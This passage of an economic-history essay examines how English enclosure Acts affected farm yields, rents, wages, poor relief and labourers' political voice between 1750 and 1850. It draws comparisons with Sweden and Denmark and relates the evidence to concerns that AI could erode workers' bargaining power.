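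The average of 11 to 14 per cent, unlike the headline figure, estimates what Acts would have done across the whole country, including parishes that were already mostly enclosed. The effect was probably larger in villages that were still largely open. Lazuka and colleagues, whose Swedish study comes up below, cite Turner's comparison of English villages for 1801. Villages that had enclosed in the previous fifty years produced 11 to 23 per cent more than villages that would enclose in the next fifty. Both groups enclosed eventually, so fewer of the comparison villages had already gained from enclosure in some other way.

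The difference in dates may explain some of the disagreement with Allen. His farms are from the late 1760s and the parish yields are from around 1836, so open-field farmers could have kept up at first and then fallen behind as new methods spread. Heldring and colleagues find that parishes with an Act grew more turnips, more often used the four-year rotation of wheat, barley, clover and turnips, and had better roads. Their residents took out slightly more farming patents. An Act could help with all of this, since a farmer with a compact block of land did not need his neighbours' agreement to change his crops, and the commissioners laid out new roads.

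### Industry and migration

Parishes with an Act also had slightly more industry. The share of their men working in manufacturing in 1831 was about 1 to 1.4 percentage points higher, against an average of 3 per cent. They were also 0.7 to 0.8 points more likely to have a textile mill, against an average of 2.6 per cent. These estimates come from simple comparisons, and most are uncertain once Heldring and colleagues allow for similarities between neighbouring parishes. A new mill might also have had more to do with water power or a nearby town than with enclosure.

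Marx thought that enclosure pushed people off the land and into factories. The 1851 census gives him some support on where people went, but little on the work they did. In the census data, Heldring and colleagues found that parishes with an enclosure Act were 3 percentage points more likely to be among those sending the largest share of their migrants to Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, a sizeable difference given the average of 5 per cent. But proximity may explain some of it, because most people moved short distances and Acts were common in the Midlands and the north, close to the new industries. Migrants from parishes with an Act were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing.

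Heldring and colleagues changed their account of what happened to the population from one draft to the next. In their January 2021 abstract, they reported that enclosed parishes had a lower population density and a smaller share of people in farming. In their 2024 abstract, they left out density and described labour moving to the industrial north. The 2024 version also adds separate evidence from rents. They reported higher yields and greater inequality in both abstracts.

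### Rents and the size of the gain

The rents come from records of charity-owned plots that the economic historian Gregory Clark assembled. Heldring and colleagues compared plots before and after enclosure with plots that had not changed. Rents in the two groups had moved similarly before enclosure. Afterwards, rents on the enclosed plots rose by about £0.25 an acre, against an average of about £1. The researchers multiplied this 25 per cent rise by land's assumed 30 per cent share of farm income to get a productivity gain of 7.5 per cent.

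A rent increase of a quarter is hard to reconcile with a 45 per cent increase in output. Suppose a parish produces 100 and pays 30 of it in rent. If output rose to 145 and farmers spent no more on labour, seed and animals, they could pay 75 in rent. With rents up by a quarter, they would pay only 37.5, leaving another 37.5 to account for. Farmers may have spent some of that on extra labour or manure and kept some as profit. Wheat was also only one of several crops. But if output rose by 11 to 14 per cent on average, only about 4 to 7 would be left over, which is much easier to believe.

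Heldring and colleagues prefer their yield figures because rents measure productivity only under strong assumptions about prices, wages and competition. They are right that rents are an imperfect measure, but if Allen is correct that part of the increase in rent was a transfer from farmers, rents could instead overstate the productivity gain, and even 7.5 per cent would be too high.

They also argue that yields must have risen a lot, or landowners would not have paid so much to enclose. This is less persuasive, because a landowner would pay for a transfer as readily as for a better harvest. It also fits poorly with their own rent figures. At a cost of £12 an acre, an extra £0.25 a year in rent is a return of about 2 per cent, well below the 5 per cent a borrower might have paid. At the older estimate of £2 to £3 an acre, the return would be 8 to 12 per cent. So either the typical cost was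 lower than £12, or the people who pushed for enclosure gained something besides higher rent on the land they already had.

Clark thought the gains from enclosure were modest. In 1998 he argued that it was generally unprofitable before 1750, after which changing prices made private property slightly more efficient and owners responded quickly to small profits. On this view, villages had kept their common fields because enclosing them was not worth the money, so no political obstacle is needed to explain the delay. Owners in the southern counties continued to enclose by private agreement, without compulsion, which fits this explanation well. The explanation fits less well where many small owners could refuse. Heldring and colleagues think everyone could see who would lose from enclosure, so the losers blocked it until Parliament let large owners overrule them.

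The size of the gain in wheat yields also matters for workers. In Baker and Conning's example, workers would almost break even with a gain of 45 per cent, but would lose about a quarter of their income with a gain of 11 to 14 per cent. A rise in wheat yields is not exactly the same as the productivity gain in that model, which holds the number of workers constant. Still, the smaller the improvement in farming, the more of landlords' gains had to come from other people.

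### What the law added to landlords' gains

Some large owners had far more land after enclosure than before. At West Haddon in Northamptonshire, the lord of the manor owned 262 acres and the right to the tithe before enclosure. Afterwards the lord owned about 600 acres, a quarter of the parish. The number of landowners there fell by 18 per cent. At Croston in Lancashire, two families with claims as lords of the manor received almost 600 acres of an 800-acre common that other villagers had also used. The number of farmers there with less than five acres fell from 68 to 40.

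Better farming cannot explain who received the land. Enclosure acts replaced tithes with land at a rate that landowners negotiated, and tithe-owners received 17.4 per cent of the land that commissioners redistributed in Warwickshire. Turner thought such awards were almost certainly worth more than the old tithes, though this is hard to judge because a tenth of the whole crop could be worth about a third of the rent. But in many places tithe-owners also avoided the cost of fencing, which was purely a decision about who should pay.

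All of this could happen without commissioners cheating, since they were following the terms of the Acts. In Baker and Conning's model, compensation is a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the gain in productivity. Countries that reorganised their farms under different rules give some idea of how much that number could vary.

### Sweden, Denmark and Mexico

Swedish villages had open fields and scattered strips much like England's, and the government also promoted enclosure to grow more food. The main difference was who held the land. Peasants owned many of the farms, the Crown let others to tenants, and nobles owned the rest. An 1803 Act let owners combine their strips into one block each, and an 1827 Act allowed more than one block where the land was uneven.

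*The Causal Effects of Enclosures on Production and Productivity* (Lazuka, Bengtsson and Svensson, 2023) follows 1,239 farms in Scania, Sweden's southernmost province, between 1781 and 1865. Priests recorded each farm's tithe, which varied with its harvest. The paper compares changes in the harvest on 438 farms that enclosed with changes over the same years on farms that had not. This accounts for any fixed difference between the farms, such as better soil, but not for everything that might have led an ambitious farmer to enclose early.

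They found that enclosure raised crop output by 39 per cent after ten years and 82 per cent after thirty, though the later figure is less certain because fewer farms have records that long. The gain averaged 20 to 25 per cent over all the years after enclosure. It was larger on farms that introduced new crops, which suggests that technique and enclosure worked together. Swedish farmers had grown some of these crops in open fields, but the crops became common only after enclosure.

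On farms that peasants owned, output rose by 20 to 25 per cent. On noble estates the estimated gain was 5 to 10 per cent, which could be due to chance, and on Crown land there was no sign of any gain. Lazuka and colleagues conclude that people farmed better when they owned the results. The result on noble land may also be weak because a landlord who owned a whole village could already rearrange it as he liked, so an enclosure may have changed less.

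Olsson and Svensson (2016) also found that Swedish landlords' land fell behind peasant farms in productivity during the century after 1750. They conclude that having so many peasant farmers helped growth. This is strong evidence that, at least in Sweden, the new farming did not need large estates or the removal of small owners.

Swedish peasants did better than English ones even though Swedish law gave objectors less protection than English practice did. *Market growth, coordination problems and control* (2022) reports that under the 1827 law, a single landowner could force a whole village to enclose. English promoters needed the support of the owners of most of the land. But Swedish farmers came out of enclosure with farms of their own, and the villagers shared the costs. According to Lazuka and colleagues, enclosure in Sweden moved little wealth from one group to another, except in Scania,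 where some landlords evicted their tenants and took over the land.

Political representation may have helped produce these laws, since Swedish freeholders and Crown tenants elected their own chamber of parliament and tenants of the nobility did not. But Crown tenants' output did not rise even though they had this representation, so the farm figures are stronger evidence for an effect of ownership than of the vote. The figures also measure harvests rather than incomes. A peasant who owned his farm paid no rent, so he probably kept most of any increase, but Lazuka and colleagues did not measure this directly, or what happened to people without a farm.

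*Winners and Losers from Enclosure*, which follows Danish land ownership from 1682 to 1895, shows that inequality rose after Denmark's enclosure reforms in areas with better soil. It attributes this to better land becoming much more productive and supporting a faster-growing population, which left more people with a very small farm or none. Inequality can rise this way without anyone losing a plot through enclosure. Some of the rise in English inequality may have the same cause. However, the Danish study compares good land with poor land, so it cannot show whether different legal terms would have changed the outcome.

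In a 2015 study by Alain de Janvry and colleagues, Mexican families migrated more after a reform gave them certificates that let them keep their claim to the land. An English cottager who lost the use of a common might also move to a town, but would have no such claim. Migration after a reform is therefore poor evidence of dispossession unless one knows who kept the land. The Mexican finding does not show how much richer or poorer the families became.

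### Technique, prices and power

New methods and changing prices explain much of why owners wanted to enclose after 1750. The gain in output was probably real by the 1830s, at about 10 to 15 per cent in an average parish and more in villages that were still open or on heavy land. But farmers had adopted many of the same methods in open fields, so technique did not make enclosure unavoidable. In Sweden, it worked at least as well for peasants who owned their farms.

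Political power had more influence on whether a parish enclosed than the economic case for enclosure might suggest. Heldring and colleagues can use MPs' decisions to measure the effect of enclosure only because those decisions changed which parishes enclosed, even among parishes with similar land. An MP's strictness about standing orders is not the same as favouritism towards landlords, but it does mean that soil and crops alone did not determine which parishes enclosed.

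Law and power explain most of how owners and villagers divided the gains. Farming technique explains less, because turnips grew equally well whether or not a tenant kept his lease, and a compact farm could belong to a peasant or a lord. The Swedish case suggests that secure ownership protected people better than a chance to object, although it protected only those who had a farm. Allen's estimate that enclosure created no extra income is probably too low for the whole period, but a weaker version of his main point holds. Landlords could gain far more from enclosure than it added to output, because the Acts also let them renegotiate rents and acquire land.

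Enclosure therefore supports the concern about AI that people who control the rules can use a productive new method to improve their own position, even when the method would work under fairer terms. It does not show a technology taking away people's influence while their legal rights stay the same, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear most.

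## When wages fell, and when they did not

When one farmer bargained with one worker, enclosure could halve what the worker could get without the job and still not change his wage. If something similar happened to English labourers, their pay fell some time after they lost the commons.

This order of events is hard to check because "wages" can mean several things. A labourer's daily wage may hold steady while farmers hire him for fewer days. His yearly earnings may hold steady while his wife loses her spinning work and the family loses its cow. A family's total income may rise while labour's share of national output falls.

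### Farm pay from 1750 to 1850

For a long time the only national series of farm wages for 1770 to 1849 was Arthur Bowley's, published in 1898. As Clark explains in *Farm Wages and Living Standards in the Industrial Revolution*, Bowley had good evidence from 1824 onwards but filled many of the earlier gaps by interpolation. Clark built a new series of day wages, and in *The long march of history* (2006) he extended it back to 1209.

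A day wage does not show how many days a man worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, therefore collected 6,800 records of men paid by the year. These men usually got board and lodging as well as cash. The paper values the board at the cost of a standard "respectability basket", which contains a year's bread, meat, beer, clothing, fuel and rent for one adult.

The table gives both kinds of pay in these baskets, using their figures. It converts Clark's day wage into a yearly income on the usual assumption of 250 days' work.

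| Decade | Enclosure by Act | Day labourer, 250 days (baskets) | Man on a yearly contract (baskets) | Days of day labour needed to match the contract | Output per head (1750s = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | Few Acts | 2.38 | 2.34 | 246 | 100 |
| 1760s | First burst | 2.22 | 2.27 | 257 | 106 |
| 1770s | First burst | 2.16 | 2.62 | 303 | 107 |
| 1780s | Lull | 2.37 | 2.89 | 305 | 108 |
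| 1790s | Second burst, from 1793 | 2.24 | 2.52 | 282 | 115 |
| 1800s | Second burst | 2.24 | 2.86 | 320 | 121 |
| 1810s | Second burst ends | 2.31 | 2.94 | 319 | 118 |
| 1820s | Few Acts | 2.64 | 3.62 | 344 | 125 |
| 1830s | Few Acts | 2.81 | 3.79 | 338 | 136 |
| 1840s | Few Acts | 2.71 | 3.83 | 353 | 151 |

The day labourer's real pay dipped in both bursts of enclosure and recovered in the lull between them. The dips came from food prices. Between the 1750s and the 1770s the day wage rose by 13 per cent, from about 11d to just over 12d, while the cost of the basket rose by 24 per cent. Expensive grain was also one of the main reasons landowners wanted to enclose, so the same rise in prices could have caused both the Acts and the dip in real pay. The timing is therefore weak evidence that enclosure affected wages immediately, as in Weitzman's model, rather than after a delay.

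Over the whole period, day labourers' real pay grew more slowly than output per head. In the 1810s their pay was 3 per cent lower than in the 1750s, although output per head had risen by 18 per cent. By the 1840s their pay was 14 per cent above its 1750s level, while output per head was 51 per cent above. Men on yearly contracts did much better, gaining 64 per cent.

### Day labourers and men hired by the year

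Humphries and Weisdorf attribute the gap between the two series to a longer working year. They argue that if men could choose between day work and a yearly contract, the two must have paid about the same over twelve months. Dividing the yearly pay by the day wage then gives the number of days a labourer worked in a year, which rises from 246 to 353.

The later figures can't be literally true for most men, since working six days a week without a holiday comes to 313 days a year. Part of the explanation is that the day wages, as Humphries and Weisdorf point out, come from the slacker seasons and so leave out the higher rates men earned at harvest. The men on yearly contracts, who included coachmen and footmen, may also have been better paid than ordinary labourers. There are only 223 records for these men from 1800 to 1850, with just 20 from the 1840s. In 1871 only 16 per cent of hired farm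 workers were on yearly contracts.

Humphries and Weisdorf check what happens if day labourers earned more than workers on yearly contracts, but not what happens if they earned less. After 1815 it seems at least as likely that they earned less. A day labourer who found 250 days' work in the 1830s earned a quarter less than a man on a yearly contract. If he found only 200 days, he earned about 2.25 baskets, less than a man working 250 days had earned in the 1750s.

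Estimates of whether a man could support a family alone depend on the wage series used. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that two adults and three children needed 3.25 baskets. The earnings of men on yearly contracts passed that level in the 1820s, but those of a day labourer working 250 days a year had not reached it by the 1840s.

The yearly contract was also worth more than its average value suggests, because it protected workers when food prices rose. A servant who ate at the farmer's table still got his dinner when bread doubled in price, while a day labourer had to buy his own. As food became more expensive, farmers took on fewer live-in servants and hired more men by the day, which moved the risk of high prices from employer to worker. One would expect workers to get worse terms like these if they had become easier to replace. Humphries and Weisdorf mention two other possible causes,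 a growing population of young people looking for work as servants and farmers' wish for privacy.

### Engels' pause

*Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) covers British workers as a whole, not only farm workers. Its averages put the start of the pause in wage growth later than one might expect from the history of enclosure.

| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
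| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Wages on average kept up with output during the first burst of Acts. They began to lag around 1800, in the middle of the second burst, and did not grow faster than output until after 1860. These dates could support the view that workers lost power first and pay later.

Allen, however, explains the stagnation of wages without bargaining power. New machines made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists invested part of these profits, and once there was enough capital to equip the growing workforce, wages rose along with output. Throughout this period, employers in his model pay workers the value of what the last worker hired adds to output, so wages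 can stagnate for decades even if no one's fallback options change.

This weakens the pause as evidence for the warning, but it does not rule out a loss of bargaining power. Allen chose his model's settings partly to match the shift of income from labour to capital, so the model's close fit to that shift is not an independent test. He also made no allowance for a longer working year. If men were working more days, some of the growth in output per worker came from extra work, and daily pay lagged further behind that growth than his yearly wages suggest.

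Clark disputes Allen's view that workers lost out. He uses a different price index and finds faster growth in real wages. He also estimates that output per person grew by only 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, compared with the usual estimate of 73 per cent. On these figures, workers gained more than anyone else. Allen replies that Clark overestimated national income around 1800 because he relied on rents from new lettings, which exceed average rents when prices are rising. Allen also shows that a milder pause in wage growth remains even with Clark's wage figures.

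Labour's share of output is just as uncertain. Allen estimates that it fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about 50 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Humphries and Weisdorf find that it fell from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to under 60 per cent in early industrialisation, then recovered to 65 per cent. On their figures, most of the fall came before 1750, so the later Acts cannot have caused most of it.

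*Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) finds that labour's share of income changed little, even though workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker. Both can be true because employers and workers face different prices. Suppose a mill pays a man 10s a week while the price of its cloth falls from 12d to 8d a yard. His wage now costs the mill 15 yards of cloth instead of 10. But if he spends it on bread, and the price of bread hasn't changed, he is no better off. On this account, workers could miss out on growth without employers gaining any power over them.

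### Winter work and the threshing machine

Hans-Joachim Voth's estimates of days worked fall by about a fifth between 1800 and 1830, while Humphries and Weisdorf's keep rising. Voth estimated hours of work from what witnesses told the courts about their day. *Greater Land Size but also Inequality?* (Duan 2024) converts his results into ten-hour days, giving 231 days a year in 1750, 343 in 1800 and 276 in 1830. A fall would make sense on farms, because soldiers came home and grain prices dropped when the war ended.

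The threshing machine made the shortage of work worse on corn-growing farms. Labourers' main job between autumn and spring had been beating grain from the straw with flails on the barn floor. A horse-driven machine could do this in a fraction of the time. Farmers had good reason to buy machines during the war, when labour was scarce, and they still had them after it became plentiful again.

The effect on a family could be severe without appearing in any series of daily wages. A man who worked 300 days at 20d earned £25 a year. If a machine took away 50 days of winter threshing, he earned £20 16s 8d, a sixth less, though his daily wage was still 20d. Clark's evidence has a related weakness. According to Humphries and Weisdorf, a large share of his 19,417 payments are rates for threshing, and a rate can stay the same while the amount of threshing shrinks.

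Enclosure probably increased winter work at first, since enclosed parishes grew more wheat per acre and it all had to be threshed. When threshing machines came, labourers who had lost a cow or free fuel had less to get them through the winter and had to turn to poor relief. This sequence is closer to the warning about AI than anything in the wage series, because people lost a fallback while employers still needed them, and machines then reduced that need. But it would have applied fully only to families that had used the common. The 85 per cent of labourers without grazing in Shaw-Taylor's villages would have lost winter work even without enclosure.

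Farms employed more men overall. Duan cites Allen's estimates that farming in England and Wales employed 612,000 men in 1750, 643,000 in 1800 and 985,000 in 1850. These totals do not show how regularly each man worked. A parish with more men and less winter work would have had many of them idle for part of the year.

### Women's pay and the loss of spinning

Women's earnings began to fall behind men's before men's days of work began to fall. Joyce Burnette found from farm accounts that a woman hired by the day earned 60 per cent of a man's wage in the 1740s and 46 per cent in the late 1840s. According to Duan, the gap widened in 1760–75, 1785–1815 and 1831–45, and the first two periods roughly match the two bursts of enclosure. Keith Snell found that the pay of female farm servants in eastern England fell between 1770 and 1790, while men's rose.

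Enclosure could have contributed to this in several ways. In the southern corn counties farmers gave up dairying, which had employed many women. Men who had lost common rights competed with married women for casual work, and farmers preferred to hire the men. At the Oakes, a farm near Sheffield, men worked all year round, but women got casual work only during the short hay harvest.

Duan tried to measure the effect of enclosure in a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. The data consist of 351 payments to women and 83 ready-made pay ratios from earlier historians' work, which Duan averaged by county and period to get 109 observations. Duan then compared women's pay, as a percentage of men's, with the amount of enclosure in each county and period.

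Women's pay fell from 73 per cent of men's in 1750–70 to 36 per cent in 1796–1824. Duan attributes about 2 percentage points of this fall, or 6 per cent of it, to enclosure. With different assumptions about men's working days, and without one unusual result from Bedfordshire, the share ranges from 1.5 to 7 per cent. Duan concludes that enclosure widened the gap but that other changes mattered far more.

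Even this small effect is doubtful. The figure of 73 per cent comes from only six observations, all in the north. Most of the fall depends on those six, because the ratio stayed between 36 and 40 per cent from 1771 onwards. They also imply, oddly, that each extra percentage point of enclosure before 1771 went with a 3-point rise in women's relative pay. The later periods differ significantly from this steep rise, but that does not show that enclosure lowered women's pay in those periods. A simpler calculation that treats all periods alike gives a negative effect that could be due to chance.

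The measure of enclosure is a bigger problem. Duan sets every county at zero in 1750 and at 100 per cent when its Acts were finished. Kent, where Parliament enclosed almost nothing, therefore has the same total change as Northamptonshire, where it enclosed more than half the land. The measure can show when a county enclosed but not how much. The data on men's wages are also weak, because they come largely from Bowley, whose early figures Clark distrusted. In Duan's averages men's daily pay falls slightly between 1771–95 and 1796–1824, while in Clark's series it rises by more than half. The dissertation is therefore not good evidence either that enclosure affected women's pay or that any effect was small.

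The loss of hand spinning is a strong rival explanation. A rural woman could earn more by spinning at home than by farm work, and she could fit it around children and housework. From the 1770s, machines took over the spinning of cotton and later of other fibres. Women who lost this income looked for farm work, which pushed down the pay of women already doing it. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (Benjamin Schneider, 2023) treats the loss of hand spinning as a case of machines putting people out of work on a large scale.

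Suppose a man earned £20 a year, his wife earned £5 from spinning and field work, and the family got £2.50 from the common. If the common closed and the wife also lost £2.50 of her spinning income, the family's income would fall by 18 per cent, from £27.50 to £22.50, with no change in the man's wage. Only half of that fall would be due to enclosure. A family that had never used the common could lose the same £2.50 from spinning, so falling family incomes in a parish do not by themselves show that its enclosure Act was the cause.

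### Prices, population and northern industry

War and bad harvests moved real wages much faster than enclosure could have. Humphries and Weisdorf hold money pay constant within each decade of their yearly figures, so changes within a decade reflect only prices. The value of a man's yearly pay fell by 26 per cent between 1792 and 1796, and rose by a third between 1801 and 1802. In Baker and Conning's example, enclosing every parish in the country lowers workers' incomes by 20 per cent, but enclosing them all would have taken decades. An effect of that size would be hard to see behind such swings in the price of bread.

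Falling prices also explain much of the improvement after the war. From the 1810s to the 1820s the day wage fell by 12 per cent, but the cost of the basket fell by 23 per cent, so real pay rose by 14 per cent. Men in regular work gained, but a man who could not find work for half the winter may not have.

Population growth also held wages down. When Allen runs his model without it, the pause disappears and wages rise with output from the start. He does not think population growth fully explains the pause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly. The difference by then was the amount of capital. He treats war, harvests and the Corn Laws (tariffs that kept imported grain expensive until 1846) as secondary.

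Industrial demand pushed wages up mainly in the north, where mills and mines competed with farmers for men. In Duan's averages, the daily pay of northern farm workers rose from about 16d in 1750–70 to 21d in 1771–95, while southern pay stayed at about 18d. These numbers have the same weaknesses as other early wage surveys, but historians generally agree that northern farm wages overtook southern ones. A northern labourer who lost a common might therefore have gained a better alternative in a nearby town, and his bargaining power could have risen after enclosure. Labourers in the rural south had fewer such alternatives, but much of the south also had few enclosure Acts, so comparing the two regions mostly measures the effect of industry.

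### Whether bargaining power went first

The order of events differs between the four outcomes.

- **Family income** moved first. A family that lost its grazing lost income as soon as the commissioners closed the common, and women's pay was falling behind by the 1770s.
- **The daily wage** lost some of its buying power in both bursts of enclosure, because of food prices, but it shows no lasting fall.
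- **Days of work** probably became scarcer after 1815, if Voth is right, and kept increasing if Humphries and Weisdorf are.
- **Labour's share** fell before 1750, fell after 1800 or hardly changed, depending on the estimate.

The claim that labourers lost power before their wages fell therefore fits the records only if "wages" means the pay of adult men. A family that kept a cow on the common lost power and income at the same time, because the cow was both its fallback and part of its income. Labourers who had never used the common may have lost power before income, since their position could have weakened as their neighbours came to depend on wages, but nobody has measured such a delay.

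None of these studies isolates the effect of enclosure on bargaining power. Heldring and colleagues have the best method for separating enclosure from other causes, but they study yields and land ownership, not wages or days of work. Humphries and Weisdorf say that the key unanswered question is why people worked more. They list several possible reasons, including a wish to buy more goods, more children to feed, the loss of alternatives to wage labour and shifts in bargaining power.

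Farm accounts that name each worker could answer part of this question. If farmers paid the going rate, a man with a cow and a man without one would earn the same for the same job. If they bargained with each man separately, the man with the cow would earn more, and his advantage would disappear once the common closed. Abler men may have been more likely to own cows, so a historian would need to follow the same men before and after the award. The accounts would also show whether men who had lost grazing worked more days, took shorter hirings or went longer between jobs.

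To separate enclosure's effect on wages from the effects of prices and spinning, one could compare places where an enclosure Bill passed with similar places where one failed on a technicality. About a fifth of Bills failed, so there should be enough places to compare, though few would have good farm accounts. The comparison would have to cover whole districts, because in Baker and Conning's model enclosure in one parish can also lower wages in neighbouring parishes.

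## What happened to political voice

Most people who used the commons could not vote before enclosure or for decades afterwards. If enclosure weakened their political voice, it did so mainly in the village, where they could speak at meetings, sign petitions or threaten trouble.

### Voting before 1832

About 85 per cent of elections went uncontested, as Heldring and colleagues report, though the number of contests varied. Voters went to the polls in 46 of 245 English constituencies in 1761 and in 88 in 1774, an unusually busy year. Heldring and colleagues also put the electorate at less than a tenth of the population, which is a generous upper limit. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) estimates that only 2 to 3 per cent of English people, or roughly one man in ten, could vote around 1831.

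In many boroughs a landowner or the government effectively chose the MPs. Elsewhere men voted in public until 1872, so a landlord could see how his tenants voted. The average MP represented 387 parishes, so a single village had little hope of pressuring him over an enclosure Bill.

Some small owners did have a vote, which they could lose through enclosure. In the counties, a man qualified by owning freehold land worth 40 shillings (£2) a year. A two-acre freehold plot worth £2.50 a year would have qualified him, and if he sold it to pay for his fences, he might have lost his vote. Other men may have gained a vote if their new plot raised their holdings to 40 shillings. Poll books, which listed how each man voted, could show which happened more often. Either way, contested elections were so rare that a county voter might wait many years to use his vote.

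### Fields, vestries and poor relief

The manor court had given a man with a few strips of land some say over cropping and grazing, at least where the lord's steward did not choose the jury. After enclosure, the court had little left to decide. A small owner gained full control of his own plot but lost his influence over everyone else's land. Labourers with no strips or grazing lost less influence, because they had played little part in running the fields.

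The other local body was the vestry, a meeting of ratepayers that dealt with parish business, including relief for the poor. The economic historian George Boyer explains that an Act of 1782 introduced giving more votes to people with more property, and that the Parish Vestry Act of 1818 extended this practice. Large property holders could have up to six votes each. Suppose a parish had five large farmers and 25 shopkeepers, craftsmen and small farmers. If everyone had one vote, the large farmers would lose 25 to 5, but if they had six votes each and the others had one, they would win 30 to 25. Labourers too poor to pay the rate had no vote under either system.

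Boyer argues that large farmers used this power to make their neighbours pay part of their wage bill. Farmers who grew grain needed many men at harvest and few in winter, but they didn't want the men to leave the district between harvests. The farmers could employ the men all year, pay them enough in summer to last the winter, or lay them off and let the parish support them.

Suppose a man needs £3 to get through the winter. If his employer supports him, the employer pays the full £3. If the parish supports him, and the large farmers pay 60 per cent of the poor rate, they pay £1.80 between them and the other ratepayers pay £1.20. The Royal Commission on the Poor Laws made the same complaint in its 1834 report, which said that relief let farmers "dismiss and resume their labourers according to their daily or even hourly want".

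How much farmers could gain this way depended on who else paid the rate. At Timworth, where four farmers paid 95 per cent of it, everyone else would have paid only 15p of the £3. One of the four could still have passed some of his costs to the other three, but the farmers as a group would have gained almost nothing. Boyer's argument is stronger for villages with many shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farms.

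It does help explain why relief spending rose from 1 per cent of national income around 1750 to 2.7 per cent in 1818–20, far more than on the continent. In the south and east, men made up about a third of the people on relief in 1760 and nearly two-thirds in 1820. A man who argued with a farmer about wages in July might have to ask the same farmer for relief in January.

Enclosure was only one of several reasons labourers needed relief. Boyer accepts Shaw-Taylor's finding that few labourers had common rights, although he thinks those who did must have suffered. He also points to the loss of spinning and other cottage work, and to farmers' growing specialisation in grain. The voting rules applied whether or not a parish had ever had an enclosure Act.

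Labourers without a vote still had some influence because the authorities feared disorder. In May 1795, when bread was expensive, magistrates at Speenhamland in Berkshire set a minimum weekly income that rose with the price of bread and the size of the family. Magistrates and parish officers in much of southern England used similar scales in years of high prices. They may have acted partly from sympathy, but preventing unrest was a recognised purpose of poor relief. This influence was unreliable because it depended on how worried the magistrates were, and they usually withdrew the scales when bread became cheaper.

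The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 reduced large farmers' control of poor relief but did not give that control to labourers. It grouped parishes into unions supervised by a national commission. The commission wanted able-bodied people to receive relief only in workhouses, where conditions were meant to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer. Many unions kept paying people in their own homes, often because this was cheaper, but real relief spending per head still fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841.

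### How Newcastle's freemen kept their moor

Commoners with more political power could defend their land. The freemen of Newcastle upon Tyne, who belonged to the town's trade companies, had the right to graze animals on a large common called the Town Moor. In December 1771 the corporation, a small group of wealthy men who ran the town, proposed to lease some of it for farming. Elizabeth Halcrow puts the area at about 89 acres, but according to another account, the corporation let the whole moor to one farmer.

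The freemen feared that a temporary enclosure would become permanent. They tore down the fences, and the dispute went to court. At the assizes in August 1773, the two sides agreed to settle it by an Act of Parliament. The 1774 Act gave the freemen ownership of the grass and the corporation ownership of the soil. The corporation could lease no more than 100 acres at a time, for seven years, and only to improve the moor.

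The freemen had several advantages over the 78 people who petitioned against enclosure at Burton Latimer. A royal charter of 1357 confirmed the town's rights to the moor. The trade companies met regularly and could organise a campaign, and the freemen paid for a good lawyer. They also made up perhaps a quarter or more of the town's men, and all of them could vote. But they kept the moor without winning an election. Sir Walter Blackett, the mayor behind the lease, was also one of the town's MPs, and he came top of the poll in October 1774 with 1,432 votes. The candidates who stood against him and his ally received 795 and 677.

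The threat to the moor also influenced radical politics. In November 1775, Thomas Spence gave a lecture in Newcastle, *The Rights of Man*, which asked whether people enjoyed the full benefit of their equal rights in land. North East Heritage Library traces his ideas about land to the dispute over the moor. Newcastle was unusual, though, because most of the freemen were craftsmen and traders with a legal title, and they were resisting a town council's lease rather than a Bill that large landowners could carry because support was measured by the value of property owned.

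### The Swing riots

Farm labourers had no such advantages, and in 1830 many of them turned to violence against property. The disturbances began in Kent in August, peaked in November and spread across most of the south and east. Labourers smashed threshing machines, burned barns and haystacks, and demanded money or higher wages. Farmers, parsons and landowners received threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. Rioters also drove out overseers of the poor, the officials who handled relief, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019).

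*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Caprettini and Voth found only 69 attacks on machines in newspapers from 1758 to 1829, though their search will have missed many.

The rioters killed nobody, and the one person who died in the riots was a rioter. The government sent in troops and set up a special commission of judges. Courts tried nearly 2,000 people and sentenced 252 to death, although the authorities hanged only 19. They also transported 481 to Australia and imprisoned 644. Many farmers who had agreed to raise wages during the riots later broke their promises.

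Caprettini and Voth studied how far threshing machines, which took away winter work, caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, and added machines listed in government-sponsored farming surveys. Of the 9,674 parishes they studied in England and Wales, 26.1 per cent of those with a recorded machine had a riot, compared with 13.6 per cent of those without one. After adjusting for population, occupations and location, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

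Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide some of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine at the time, and English farmers preferred to grow it on lighter soils. A parish with only heavy clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy clay. If soil affected riots only through machines, each machine caused 0.218 divided by 0.034, or about 6.4 riots.

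That figure overstates the effect of each machine, because most machines never appeared in the sources. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the sources recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, each machine caused about 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

Another problem is that lighter soil could have led to riots through wheat farming itself, because by Boyer's account grain farmers laid off more men in winter even without machines. Caprettini and Voth found no clear relation between soil and relief spending per head or unrest before 1830, which makes this less likely, but they had relief figures for only 1,251 parishes.

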